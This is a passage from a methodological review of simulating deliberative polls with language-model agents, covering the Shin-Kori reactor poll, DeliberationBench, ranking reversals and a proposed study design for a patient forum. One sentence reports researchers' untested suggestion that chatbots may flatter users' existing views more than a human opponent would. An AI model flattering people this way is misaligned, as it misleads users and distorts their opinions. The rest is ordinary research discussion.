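The number of agents that changed sides also depended on one line in their instructions. When Jang and colleagues reminded each agent of its first answer before it spoke, the share that changed sides fell from 48% to zero for GPT-6-sol and to between 1% and 15% for the other models. Someone running such a simulation could therefore report that about half the public would change its mind, or that hardly anyone would, depending on whether they included that line.

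Reading the transcripts would not reveal the problem. Two other language models scored the discussions for justification, respect, concern for the common good, and how far speakers responded to each other. Discussions in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high as the rest on everything except concern for the common good. These scores are not very reliable, because two of the researchers who rated a sample by hand often disagreed with each other.

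### The Shin-Kori poll with 498 agents

In 2017, a South Korean committee held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. It surveyed the panel before providing any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. Among panel members who chose a side, the share for resuming construction went from 57.0% to 59.3% and then 59.2%.

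Jang and colleagues rebuilt the poll with 498 agents per model. They based each agent on the record of a real respondent to the first survey, choosing records that matched the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent received the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. It gave a first answer, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then discussed the question in a group of six for three rounds.

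| Share for resuming construction | First answer | After the summaries | After discussion | After monologues | After discussion, when told the respondent's real first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% | 53.8% |
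| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% | 43.2% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% | 52.8% |

All six simulated discussions ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. If we had assumed that nobody would change their mind, we would have predicted 57.0% support for resuming, which is 2.2 points from the final result, whereas the simulations missed by 10 to 29 points.

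That comparison favours the baseline, which uses the panel's real first answers. The last column is fairer, because the agents were told which side their respondent had first taken, unless the respondent was undecided. They still missed by 5 to 16 points. They came closer mostly because they took the side they were given, so the improvement is little evidence of how well they understand deliberation.

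A model can also match the panel at one stage while wrongly predicting how opinion changed. After the summaries, Qwen-3.8-flash's predicted share was only about 2 points from the panel's, but it had fallen 28 points while the panel's had risen slightly.

The models had some information about Korean opinion on nuclear power. In 21 comparisons between groups of respondents, such as supporters of different parties, they correctly identified the more favourable group 17 to 21 times. But their estimates of the share of a group that favoured resuming were off by 10 to 32 percentage points on average.

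#### The undecided

The percentages above leave out undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at first to 3.3% by the end. The "nobody changes" baseline misses this drop. When undecided counts as a third answer, the baseline's total variation distance from the final result is about 32 points. All six simulations, which the researchers also surveyed with an undecided option, were closer, at 13 to 29 points.

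However, a slightly better rule beats them easily. If we assume that undecided people will eventually split the same way as those who have already chosen, we predict 57% for resuming and 43% for halting, which is less than 4 points from the real outcome. The forum's moderators should include a rule like this among their baselines whenever many members tick "no opinion" in the first survey.

#### Did the models remember the result?

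A language model's training data may include reports of a 2017 poll. When asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. The models then simulated a majority for halting it anyway, so memory of the outcome can't explain the failure.

Recognising the real case might still have helped the models a little. Jang and colleagues repeated the simulation with the reactors renamed "Garam units 1 and 2", the date removed, and nearby places disguised. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real result, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final share for resuming construction fell from 45.0% to 18.7%. The real name may have been pulling these models towards the outcome they remembered. The disguise was also weak, because the summaries kept details such as construction costs and a 2016 earthquake in Gyeongju. Publishing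 predictions before a poll takes place would be a much cleaner test.

#### How far the result reaches

Shin-Kori is only one poll, and its panel's split between the two sides hardly moved. That makes the prediction that nobody changes unusually hard to beat, and the poll can't show whether a simulation would anticipate a large shift like the one in Japan. The simulated discussion was also limited. Real participants had three days, with experts to question and moderators to help them, whereas each agent made three short statements. A fuller simulated discussion might improve the answers given after it, but it wouldn't correct the first answers, which differed significantly from the panel's in five of the six models.

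Five facts also give an agent little information. The forum's joining survey, which included questions about privacy and trust in doctors, would give it more. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and did not train them on human discussions. The committee never released individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the agents that changed their opinions correspond to the people who did.

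Another experiment in the study suggests why agents might be poor substitutes for people in a discussion. Jang and colleagues gave each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the source. When the argument appeared as the agent's own previous statement, 81–93% of agents switched sides, depending on the model. When it came from another participant, 10–57% switched, fewer than when the argument had no source. The researchers did not run this experiment on people, who may also trust a stranger's argument less than one with no source. But the result fits the monologue finding, since both suggest that agents are swayed more by their own words than by anyone else's.

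### Too alike, and too quick to agree

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compares groups of agents with real citizens' assemblies on 12 topics, including climate policy, health care and a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle. It uses 1,980 runs with five agents each. The agents answered a survey twice in every run, and in two thirds of the runs they also discussed the topic for two rounds.

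The discussions sounded as good as human ones. On an automated scale of discussion quality from 0 to 4, they averaged 2.94, compared with 2.98 for a real European deliberative poll. Flechtner argues that such scores capture how participants talk and miss whether they reason together. To measure the latter, the study uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a few dozen considerations about an issue and rank several policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings correlate and how strongly their rankings do:

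index = 1 − 2 × average gap between the two correlations, over all pairs

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 and their rankings at 0.5, the gap is 0.3 and the index for that pair is 0.4. Two people can disagree about both the considerations and the policies and still have a high index of 1, as long as they disagree about both to the same degree.

The index rose by an average of 0.099 in the human assemblies and 0.029 among agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. Among these agents, it fell on some ethically contested topics, such as begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. The agents also began with much more similar views than the people did. The average distance between two agents' survey answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 between two people. After discussion, people's views were slightly closer together, while the agents' views were slightly further apart.

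The similarity is unsurprising, because the agents had no personas and most groups consisted of copies of a single model. Flechtner therefore ran a pilot of 60 discussions with personas based on clusters of real assembly members' answers. The distance between agents rose to 27.7, which was greater than the distance between people, but the index still didn't improve. During deliberation, people's policy rankings had converged even more than their views of the considerations. Agents came to agree more about the considerations, but their rankings stayed about as far apart as before. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, so its results are preliminary.

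Flechtner extends the criticism to generative social choice. This goes further than the evidence, because generative social choice relies on predictions of individual ratings, which Fish and colleagues tested with good results. A model can predict individual ratings well even if agents fail to deliberate like people.

Two other studies started with agents that really disagreed and found that groups of agents agree too much. That starting point may explain the apparent contradiction with Flechtner's finding that agents drift apart. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each agent one participant's initial answer. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full consensus, depending on how it was counted. In comparisons that scored people and agents as similarly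 as possible, the agent groups' rate was 34 to 44 percentage points higher. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, whereas agents almost always did. A forum simulation would likewise miss the members who follow a discussion without posting and don't change their opinions.

*DEBATE* (2025) reports the same excessive agreement on matters of opinion. It contains discussions among people in the United States on 107 topics, with each person's private opinions as well as their public messages. The researchers trained three small language models on part of this data. On groups and topics the models had not seen, the training reduced the agents' excessive agreement and brought their positions closer to people's. The agents still differed from people in how they changed their opinions, but the result suggests that at least some of the failures come from using models that haven't been trained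 on such discussions.

Matching the direction of a shift isn't enough to show that a simulation works. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models judge moral dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three. After six rounds of discussion, agents judged directly harming one person to save several more acceptable, although GPT-4.1 showed this effect only in groups of three. Some human groups shift in the same direction, which research attributes to greater attention to consequences, but several models seemed instead to give less weight to breaking moral rules. Because of this difference, the simulation could match people on one dilemma and fail on the next. It would also have predicted the wrong direction for the Japanese students in the study by Hashimoto and colleagues, who became less utilitarian after discussion.

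The experiment doesn't show that the agents influenced each other, either. Keshmirian and colleagues compared groups of agents with agents that judged a dilemma alone, but didn't test agents that wrote six rounds of statements alone. Given the Korean monologues, some of the shift might have occurred without discussion.

Agents and people may also respond differently to hearing both sides from experts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two AI systems about a scientific or technological development. Most of the language models that judged the debates made no comparable gain, though some had less room to improve because they already answered about 85% of the questions correctly before the debate. The questions also had correct answers,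 unlike the question of whether members accept post history.

### When people talk to a model

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured how talking to a language model influences people's opinions. Its 4,088 US participants gave opinions on policy proposals, chatted with one of six models, and then gave their opinions again. The study also involved deliberative polls, but it did not test whether the models could predict anybody's answers.

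The 65 proposals came from four US deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Some concern the forum's own subject, such as whether chatbots should use a person's past conversations if she knows and can delete them. Three-quarters of participants discussed their assigned topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel.

Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain support after the chats too. The relationship was statistically significant for both the US politics proposals and the chatbot proposals. Hewitt and colleagues found no sign of it among people who had talked about travel, so the topic of the conversation mattered. Which model people talked to made little difference to their opinions.

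Yet the chats did not narrow the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. That gap shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the deliberative polls, but barely changed (+0.03 points) after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may flatter people's existing views more than a human opponent would, though they did not test this.

They propose deliberative polls as a standard for judging whether a model's influence is healthy, and warn against training models to match the polls. The study also raises the possibility that the forum's moderators could let a sample of members chat with an assistant about post history, then use the resulting shift in their opinions to forecast the effect of a weekend of discussion. This forecast would have the advantage of using real members' answers rather than simulated ones, but nobody has shown that it would be more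 accurate than predicting that nobody changes their mind. It could get the direction of change right and the size badly wrong, and it would probably overestimate how far apart opposing camps remain.

### The case for simulating discussions

Supporters of simulation reasonably point out that most decisions will never get a deliberative poll. A small organisation can't afford one, and in an emergency there may be no time. A simulated discussion takes minutes, and researchers can repeat it with a different briefing or different groups, which would be very expensive with people. Many supporters want simulations to supplement human discussion rather than replace it, and some would also use them to train discussion moderators.

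*Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues that agents are more useful for what they write than for how they vote. Agents that answer freely can produce arguments, counterarguments and possible compromises that nobody listed in advance. Researchers can use these to improve their questions before recruiting participants.

The Korean study gives this idea some support. GPT-6-sol's agents averaged 2.3 different reasons in their first statement and 4.1 over the whole debate, and about three-quarters gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues therefore see more promise in using agents to find arguments than to simulate a public. But they had no record of the arguments real people make on these questions, so they couldn't check whether the agents' list was complete or whose concerns it left out.

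A simulation for finding arguments also needs a different design from one for predicting opinions. In a smaller comparison, 61% of agents gave reasons for both sides in ordinary debates. When the instructions fixed each agent's position, the share rose to 85–87%, even though no agent changed position. Moderators who want a list of arguments can fix the agents' positions, because they don't need a realistic number of agents to change sides.

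The forum could test such a list at its next weekend of discussion. Before the event, the moderators would save the arguments that the agents produced about crisis alerts. Afterwards, two people who hadn't seen the agents' list would write down every argument members made. Suppose members made 25 arguments and the agents had found 18 of them. Which seven the agents missed would matter more than the score of 72%. If most of the seven came from members who had been through a crisis, the list would have been a poor basis for the briefing, because it left out arguments from the people the alerts are meant to help.

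## Comparing models on several targets and reporting the result

The forum's moderators are choosing between two models. If one of them is better on quick, reflected and deliberated judgments alike, the moderators can pick it without deciding which target matters most. They do have to decide if the models' ranking reverses from one target to another.

### When a ranking reverses

Suppose the moderators test models A and B on four new behaviours for the assistant: summarising long threads, reminding members to take their medicine, introducing members with the same illness to each other, and drafting replies for members to edit and post. Each model predicts one acceptance rate per behaviour, and the moderators score the same predictions twice, against answers from before and after a weekend of discussion.

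| Behaviour (all figures invented) | Accept at first | Accept after discussion | A predicts | B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thread summaries | 70% | 52% | 68% | 55% |
| Medicine reminders | 40% | 56% | 42% | 52% |
| Introductions | 55% | 61% | 52% | 60% |
| Draft replies | 30% | 44% | 33% | 42% |

Model A's average error is 2.5 points against the first answers and 12.5 points against the answers given after the discussion. Model B's average error is 11 points against the first answers and 2.5 points against the later ones.

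A little algebra shows when this happens. For each behaviour, let a and b be the two predictions, t the first acceptance rate and d the shift. Let D(t) be the sum of A's squared misses minus the sum of B's, so that a negative number means A is ahead. On the later target, the squared misses are (a − t − d)² and (b − t − d)². Subtracting one from the other cancels the d² terms and leaves:

D(t + d) = D(t) − 2 × sum of d(a − b)

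In the example, D(t) is 26 − 538 = −512. The four products d(a − b) are −234, −160, −48 and −126, which sum to −568. D(t + d) is therefore −512 + 1,136 = 624, so B is ahead.

If the models agree on a behaviour, a − b is zero, so that behaviour can't affect the change however far opinion moves. The ranking reverses only if opinion moves far enough towards the trailing model where the two disagree. Here the models would have tied if opinion had moved 45% as far as it did, with acceptance of thread summaries falling to about 62%.

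The moderators can work out how safe A's lead is before any discussion takes place. The two sets of predictions differ by 13, 10, 8 and 9 points, or 40 in total. If every acceptance rate moved towards B by the same amount, a move of 6.4 points (512 ÷ 80) would erase the lead. Average opinions moved by about 9 points out of 100 in the 21 deliberative polls described earlier, so a reversal is a real possibility. If the lead were three times as large, erasing it would take a move of about 19 points on every behaviour, and the moderators could be fairly confident in it.

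The formula also implies that random error in the human data adds the same expected amount to both models' squared misses, so it cancels out when the moderators subtract one from the other. A small sample therefore doesn't favour either model on average, but it does make the difference between them less certain.

### Rescoring the Shin-Kori poll

The Korean poll on nuclear reactors is a real but limited example. Jang and colleagues published the share of simulated participants who favoured resuming construction at each stage, alongside the real panel's share. The errors below are calculated from those rounded shares, so a few differ by 0.1 from the published ones.

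| Model | First answers against panel's first | First answers against panel's last | After the summaries | After discussion | Shift from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 24.6 | 22.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-6-sol | 10.0 | 12.2 | 18.3 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6-luna | 12.5 | 10.3 | 4.0 | 14.2 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.8 | 16.0 | 20.7 | 10.1 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.3 | 30.5 | 25.3 | 28.6 | 0.3 |
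| Qwen-3.8-flash | 32.0 | 29.8 | 2.1 | 16.2 | 48.2 |

The first two columns score the same fixed answers against two targets. Claude-Haiku-5.5 leads on both, but on the second, GPT-6-luna overtakes GPT-6-sol and Qwen-3.8-flash overtakes DeepSeek-V4.1. With a single question, two models tie when the real share is halfway between their predictions. The halfway points for these pairs are 58.25% and 58.85%, and the panel's share passed both when it rose from 57.0% to 59.2%. This small shift reversed the rankings only because the models in each pair had missed by similar amounts in opposite directions.

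We can conclude little from these swaps. GPT-6-sol's first miss has a 95% interval from 4.3 to 15.4 points and GPT-6-luna's from 6.4 to 18.7, so we can't tell which was closer to begin with. The swaps also change from run to run. Jang and colleagues repeated the first survey before the sealed monologues, and by the same calculation only GPT-6-luna and GPT-4.1-mini swap in that repeat. In another repeat, before the debates in which agents were told their respondent's real first answer, that pair swaps and so do DeepSeek-V4.1 and Qwen-3.8-flash. Claude-Haiku-5.5 stays first every time.

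The columns for the later stages show a different comparison, because the agents answered again after reading the summaries and again after the discussion. Claude-Haiku-5.5 led at first, Qwen-3.8-flash after the summaries and GPT-4.1-mini after the discussion. Qwen-3.8-flash went from last place to first through the 28-point fall described earlier, which was in the wrong direction.

DeepSeek-V4.1, by contrast, predicted a rise of 1.9 points over the whole poll, close to the panel's 2.2, but its predicted final share was nearly 29 points too low. Its success on the size of the rise is modest, because predicting that nobody changes also beats the other five models.

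A model's score for the level of opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well it predicts the shift, and researchers should report a score for each. They also need more than one question to rank models. The ranking already changes between stages of the Shin-Kori poll, and nobody can estimate from that poll alone how much it would change with another topic.

### What the claim of reversal rests on

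No published study appears to have scored the same fixed predictions against quick, reflected and deliberated judgments of the same questions. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) comes closest. Wali and Tayyab built personas from the 526 participants in the first America in One Room, using 13 facts about each person, such as party, age and income. The personas answered the poll's questions, received a balanced briefing and answered again without seeing their first answers. They then compared the shifts in five models' answers with the shifts in the real participants' answers.

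Wali and Tayyab focus on five statements about supporters of the other party, such as "They just don't know enough". On average, ratings on a 0–10 scale fell by 0.21 points among people, rose by 0.50 among GPT-5.1's personas and fell by 1.36 among Gemini 2.0 Flash's. They conclude that GPT-5.1 moves in the wrong direction and that Gemini moves in the right direction but 5–7 times too far.

The second conclusion depends on a questionable average. A high rating indicates hostility on four of the statements but charity on the fifth, which says that the other side has good reasons. Wali and Tayyab average the raw shifts, so the rise in participants' ratings of the fifth statement cancels much of the fall in their ratings of the other four. If we reverse the fifth scale, participants became less hostile by 0.62 points and Gemini's personas by 1.31, about twice as much. GPT-5.1's personas still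 became more hostile, by 0.53 points.

The published averages also allow a test for ranking reversal:

| Average miss on the five statements (arithmetic, scale 0–10) | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| First answers against people's first answers | 1.57 | 0.74 |
| First answers against people's final answers | 1.32 | 1.03 |
| Answers after the briefing against people's final answers | 1.15 | 1.43 |

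With each model's first answers held fixed, Gemini is closer than GPT-5.1 to both human targets. GPT-5.1 is closer only when each model's new answers replace its first ones, even though its answers moved in the wrong direction. Both models also predicted individual shifts less accurately than the assumption that nobody changes. That assumption was off by 0.62 points, compared with 1.15 for GPT-5.1 and 1.34 for Gemini. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the people had a weekend of discussion and the personas had only a briefing.

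The case for expecting reversals is therefore partly indirect. The algebra is certain, and we have decent evidence that people's answers shift in a consistent direction on some questions. Shifts in random directions would tend to cancel in the sum. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that a forced delay makes people judge rules more by their literal text, so a model that reads rules literally would match the delayed answers better. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts separately and then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% changed in the same direction, apparently because one expert had missed a contradiction. That study concerns facts, where discussion can correct mistakes, so similar one-way shifts in approval are less certain.

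Nobody has measured how often real models disagree with each other in the direction that people's judgments later move. Reversals can happen, but they may be rare among models that differ a lot in quality.

### Rankings that change with the way ratings are combined

Rankings can also change without anyone changing their opinion. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) study how rankings of AI systems depend on the method for combining raters' labels. To measure a ranking's stability, they rank the systems using all raters, repeatedly rank them again using a random subset of raters, and average the rank correlations between the full ranking and the new ones. A value of 1 means the order was the same for every subset.

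A majority vote can be unstable because one rater can flip a close item from 0 to 1. STABLEVAL gives partial credit instead. It estimates how strict or lenient each rater is, then uses that to estimate the probability that a response is bad, partly good or good. With probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% and credits of 0, 0.5 and 1, the response scores 0.75.

The scoring method made the most difference where raters disagreed a lot. On MT-Bench, a collection of expert judgments of six chatbots, the raters agreed unanimously on only 16.6% of responses, and partial credit gave more stable rankings than a majority vote. On ConvAbuse, which contains ratings of abusive conversations, they agreed unanimously on 78.4%, and every method gave the same, perfectly stable ranking. But ConvAbuse compares only two systems, so the ranking could change only if they swapped places. On a small set of medical summaries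 with few raters, the majority vote was slightly more stable than partial credit.

The forum can use the stability measure, but STABLEVAL's method of combining ratings would be a poor fit. The method assumes that each response has a true quality level and that raters report it with errors. A member who objects to every use of old posts would look like an overly strict rater, and her objections would count for less. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that such a method could hide minority views if people misuse it. The method also assumes that raters judge independently, which members of the same discussion group don't.

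The moderators should combine members' answers in the same way for every target they compare. Suppose 52% of members accept a behaviour, model A predicts 49% and model B predicts 75%. A is far closer to the acceptance rate, but only B predicts the majority verdict correctly. If the moderators scored quick ratings by acceptance rate and an assembly by its verdict, A could do better on the first and B on the second, and they could mistake that difference for an effect of deliberation.

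### A study with all three targets

The forum could run the missing study itself. A random sample of 3,000 members first rates 48 behaviours. Forty-eight is a lot to cover in a weekend but not unrealistic, since participants in America in One Room answered 47 policy questions in five areas. The moderators then draw 720 of the members who say they would be willing to attend and randomly assign them to three groups of 240.

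| Group | Between the two surveys | What the second survey provides |
|---|---|---|
| Re-asked | Nothing | The change that comes from asking twice |
| Reflection | Reads a briefing and thinks it over alone for a few days | Reflected judgments |
| Discussion | Reads the same briefing and attends a weekend in groups of 12 | Deliberated judgments |

All three groups take the second survey in private and at the same time, with the same wording as the first survey. The moderators subtract the re-asked group's change from the change in each of the other two groups. The polls that Goyal and colleagues studied had a comparable control group, but no group that only reflected.

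#### Fixing the predictions

Before the first survey opens, each model predicts one set of acceptance rates for members' current opinions and another for their opinions after discussion. To test whether the models' ranking reverses between targets, the moderators score the first set on all three, so any change in the ranking must come from differences in members' judgments. They use the second set to test whether a model can predict how opinions shift after discussion.

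The moderators should store the exact model version and prompt with the predictions. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, asked three successive versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate how harmful various claims were, sometimes from a man's or a woman's point of view. For claims about Black Americans, the ratings given from a man's point of view rose by 2.05 points between the June and November 2023 versions. Those models are long out of date, but an update can still change the predictions while the product name stays the same. Predictions can also vary within one version. Jang and colleagues' models changed 5–30% of their answers when asked the same thing again, so it is worth averaging several runs.

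Neumann and colleagues also suggest checks that can rule out a model before anyone pays for a survey. For example, the prediction for an average person should lie between the predictions for the groups that make up the population. If a model predicts that 40% of members who have been in a crisis accept crisis alerts, and that 70% of other members do, then a prediction of 80% for all members fails the check. None of the models they tested passed every check.

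If members answer on a five-point scale, the moderators should also score how well each model predicts the spread of answers. All five of Wali and Tayyab's models gave answers that varied much less than people's. A model can predict the right average and still leave out nearly everyone who strongly objects. Flechtner found that the spread can also change during discussion, among both people and agents.

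#### Deciding whether a reversal is real

To measure how certain a ranking is, the moderators can use a paired bootstrap. They draw 48 behaviours at random from the original 48, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They redraw the members in the same way, but take whole discussion groups because people in a group influence each other. They then calculate both models' average misses on this new dataset and take the difference. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. They use the same draw for both models because a behaviour that is hard to predict usually increases both models' misses.

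*Pander Score* (2026), which ranks models by how much they defer to their users, uses a paired bootstrap of this kind and doesn't count a swap between statistically tied models as a real change. The forum should do the same. A reversal is well supported if the interval for A minus B lies entirely below zero on one target and entirely above zero on another. A clear lead for A on quick ratings followed by a tie after discussion is weaker evidence of a reversal, because the tie may only mean that 240 people were too few to separate the models.

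With more models, some apparent reversals will occur by chance. Six models make 15 pairs, so three targets require 45 comparisons. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), which ranks models on exam questions, handles this problem by widening the interval for every pair. It uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With 45 comparisons, each interval becomes about two-thirds wider, but researchers can then choose any group of models to compare after seeing the results, without a further correction.

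If there is time for only 12 behaviours over the weekend, the moderators can use the reversal formula to pick the ones on which two models' predictions differ most, since those separate the models best. But they shouldn't report the average miss on those 12 as the models' general accuracy, because they picked behaviours on which the models disagree unusually strongly.

### Correcting a large sample with a small one

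Discussion takes a lot of time and effort, so the forum will always have far more quick ratings than deliberated ones. The small deliberated sample can still be used to correct the large quick one, provided the people who deliberated also gave quick ratings.

Take thread summaries, which 70% of the 3,000 members accept at first. Of the 240 members at the weekend, 192 accepted them at first. That is 80%, so the people who came were keener than the rest. Suppose 122 of those 192 still accept the feature afterwards, as do 12 of the 48 who had rejected it. The weekend group ends at 134 out of 240, or 56%. To correct for its keen start, the moderators apply each subgroup's final acceptance rate to the mix of first answers in the large sample:

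0.70 × 63.5% + 0.30 × 25% = 52%

This assumes that members who stayed at home would have reacted like attenders who gave the same first answer. That could be false, for example if people with little trust in the moderators both stay away and are harder to persuade. The joining survey can help because it lets the moderators split the attenders by trust in doctors or by age as well as by first answer.

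The correction removes a bias, but it doesn't turn 240 deliberating members into 3,000. If the large sample is very large, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from this many deliberating members:

effective number = n ÷ (1 − r²)

Here n is the number of people who deliberated and r is the correlation between their first and final answers. In the example r is about 0.31, so the 240 members count as roughly 265, and the margin of error narrows only from 6.3 to 6.0 points. With a correlation of 0.8 they would count as about 667, so quick ratings help most when discussion changes answers least. Members influence each other within groups, which lowers all these counts.

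The moderators also have to make a separate correction for each behaviour. In the table at the start of this section, acceptance rises by 4.5 points on average. Adding 4.5 points to every quick result would still leave an average error of about 11 points, compared with 13.5 without any correction, because acceptance of thread summaries fell by 18 points while acceptance of the others rose. The forum has no measured shift to apply to behaviours that nobody has discussed.

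Wali and Tayyab propose using a small deliberative poll to correct the model. If a model's personas move too far, researchers would use the poll to estimate by what factor and shrink the predicted shifts accordingly. A single factor would be unreliable in their own data, where Gemini's falls from about 6.5 to about 2 once the fifth statement's scale is reversed. Shrinking also can't correct the prediction for that statement, because people became a full point more charitable on it while Gemini's personas became slightly less charitable. Wali and Tayyab do advise against using a model at all if it moves the wrong way on questions about identity.

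### A reporting statement for the forum

A reader of the forum's results needs to know which judgments stand behind each score, and whether a model did better than an ordinary survey would have. The moderators could publish something like this, with real figures in place of the invented ones:

The forum tested how well two language models, A and B, predict the share of members who accept each of 48 possible behaviours of an AI assistant. Both models made their predictions on 2 March, before any member had answered, and each prediction is the average of ten runs. The exact model versions, prompts and survey questions are in the appendix. The moderators invited 5,200 randomly chosen members, and 3,000 of them gave quick ratings. Reflected judgments come from 240 members who read a briefing and considered it alone. Deliberated judgments come from another 240, who read the same briefing and discussed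 it for a weekend in 20 groups. All scores use acceptance rates among members with an opinion. On a typical behaviour, 9% of members had no opinion at first and 3% had none after the weekend.

| Average miss of the same predictions, in points | Quick | Reflected | Deliberated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.1 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Model B | 7.4 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| A minus B, with 95% interval | −4.3 (−5.9 to −2.7) | −0.3 (−2.1 to 1.5) | 4.6 (1.9 to 7.3) |
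| Members' own first answers as the prediction | – | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| A perfect model, given the sample size | about 0.7 | about 2.6 | about 3.2 |

> Model A is better at predicting what members say now, and model B is closer to what they say after discussion. The test shows no clear difference between the models on reflected judgments, which members' own first answers predict better than either model does. Neither model can predict how discussion changes opinion. When the moderators asked for the shift, A was off by 8.5 points and B by 9.3, while assuming the same change as in a group that was simply asked twice was off by 7.9. B's good result after discussion therefore doesn't show that it models why members change their minds. Both models also predicted too few strong objections after discussion, at 9% and 11% of answers when the real figure was 17%. The members who took part in the weekend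 had volunteered, and at first they accepted more of the behaviours than other members did, so the moderators corrected the deliberated results for this difference. The forum has not repeated the weekend with different experts. These scores apply to the 48 behaviours and to members of this forum in March. They do not show that members who weren't at the weekend have changed their minds, or that they would accept a rule based on its results.
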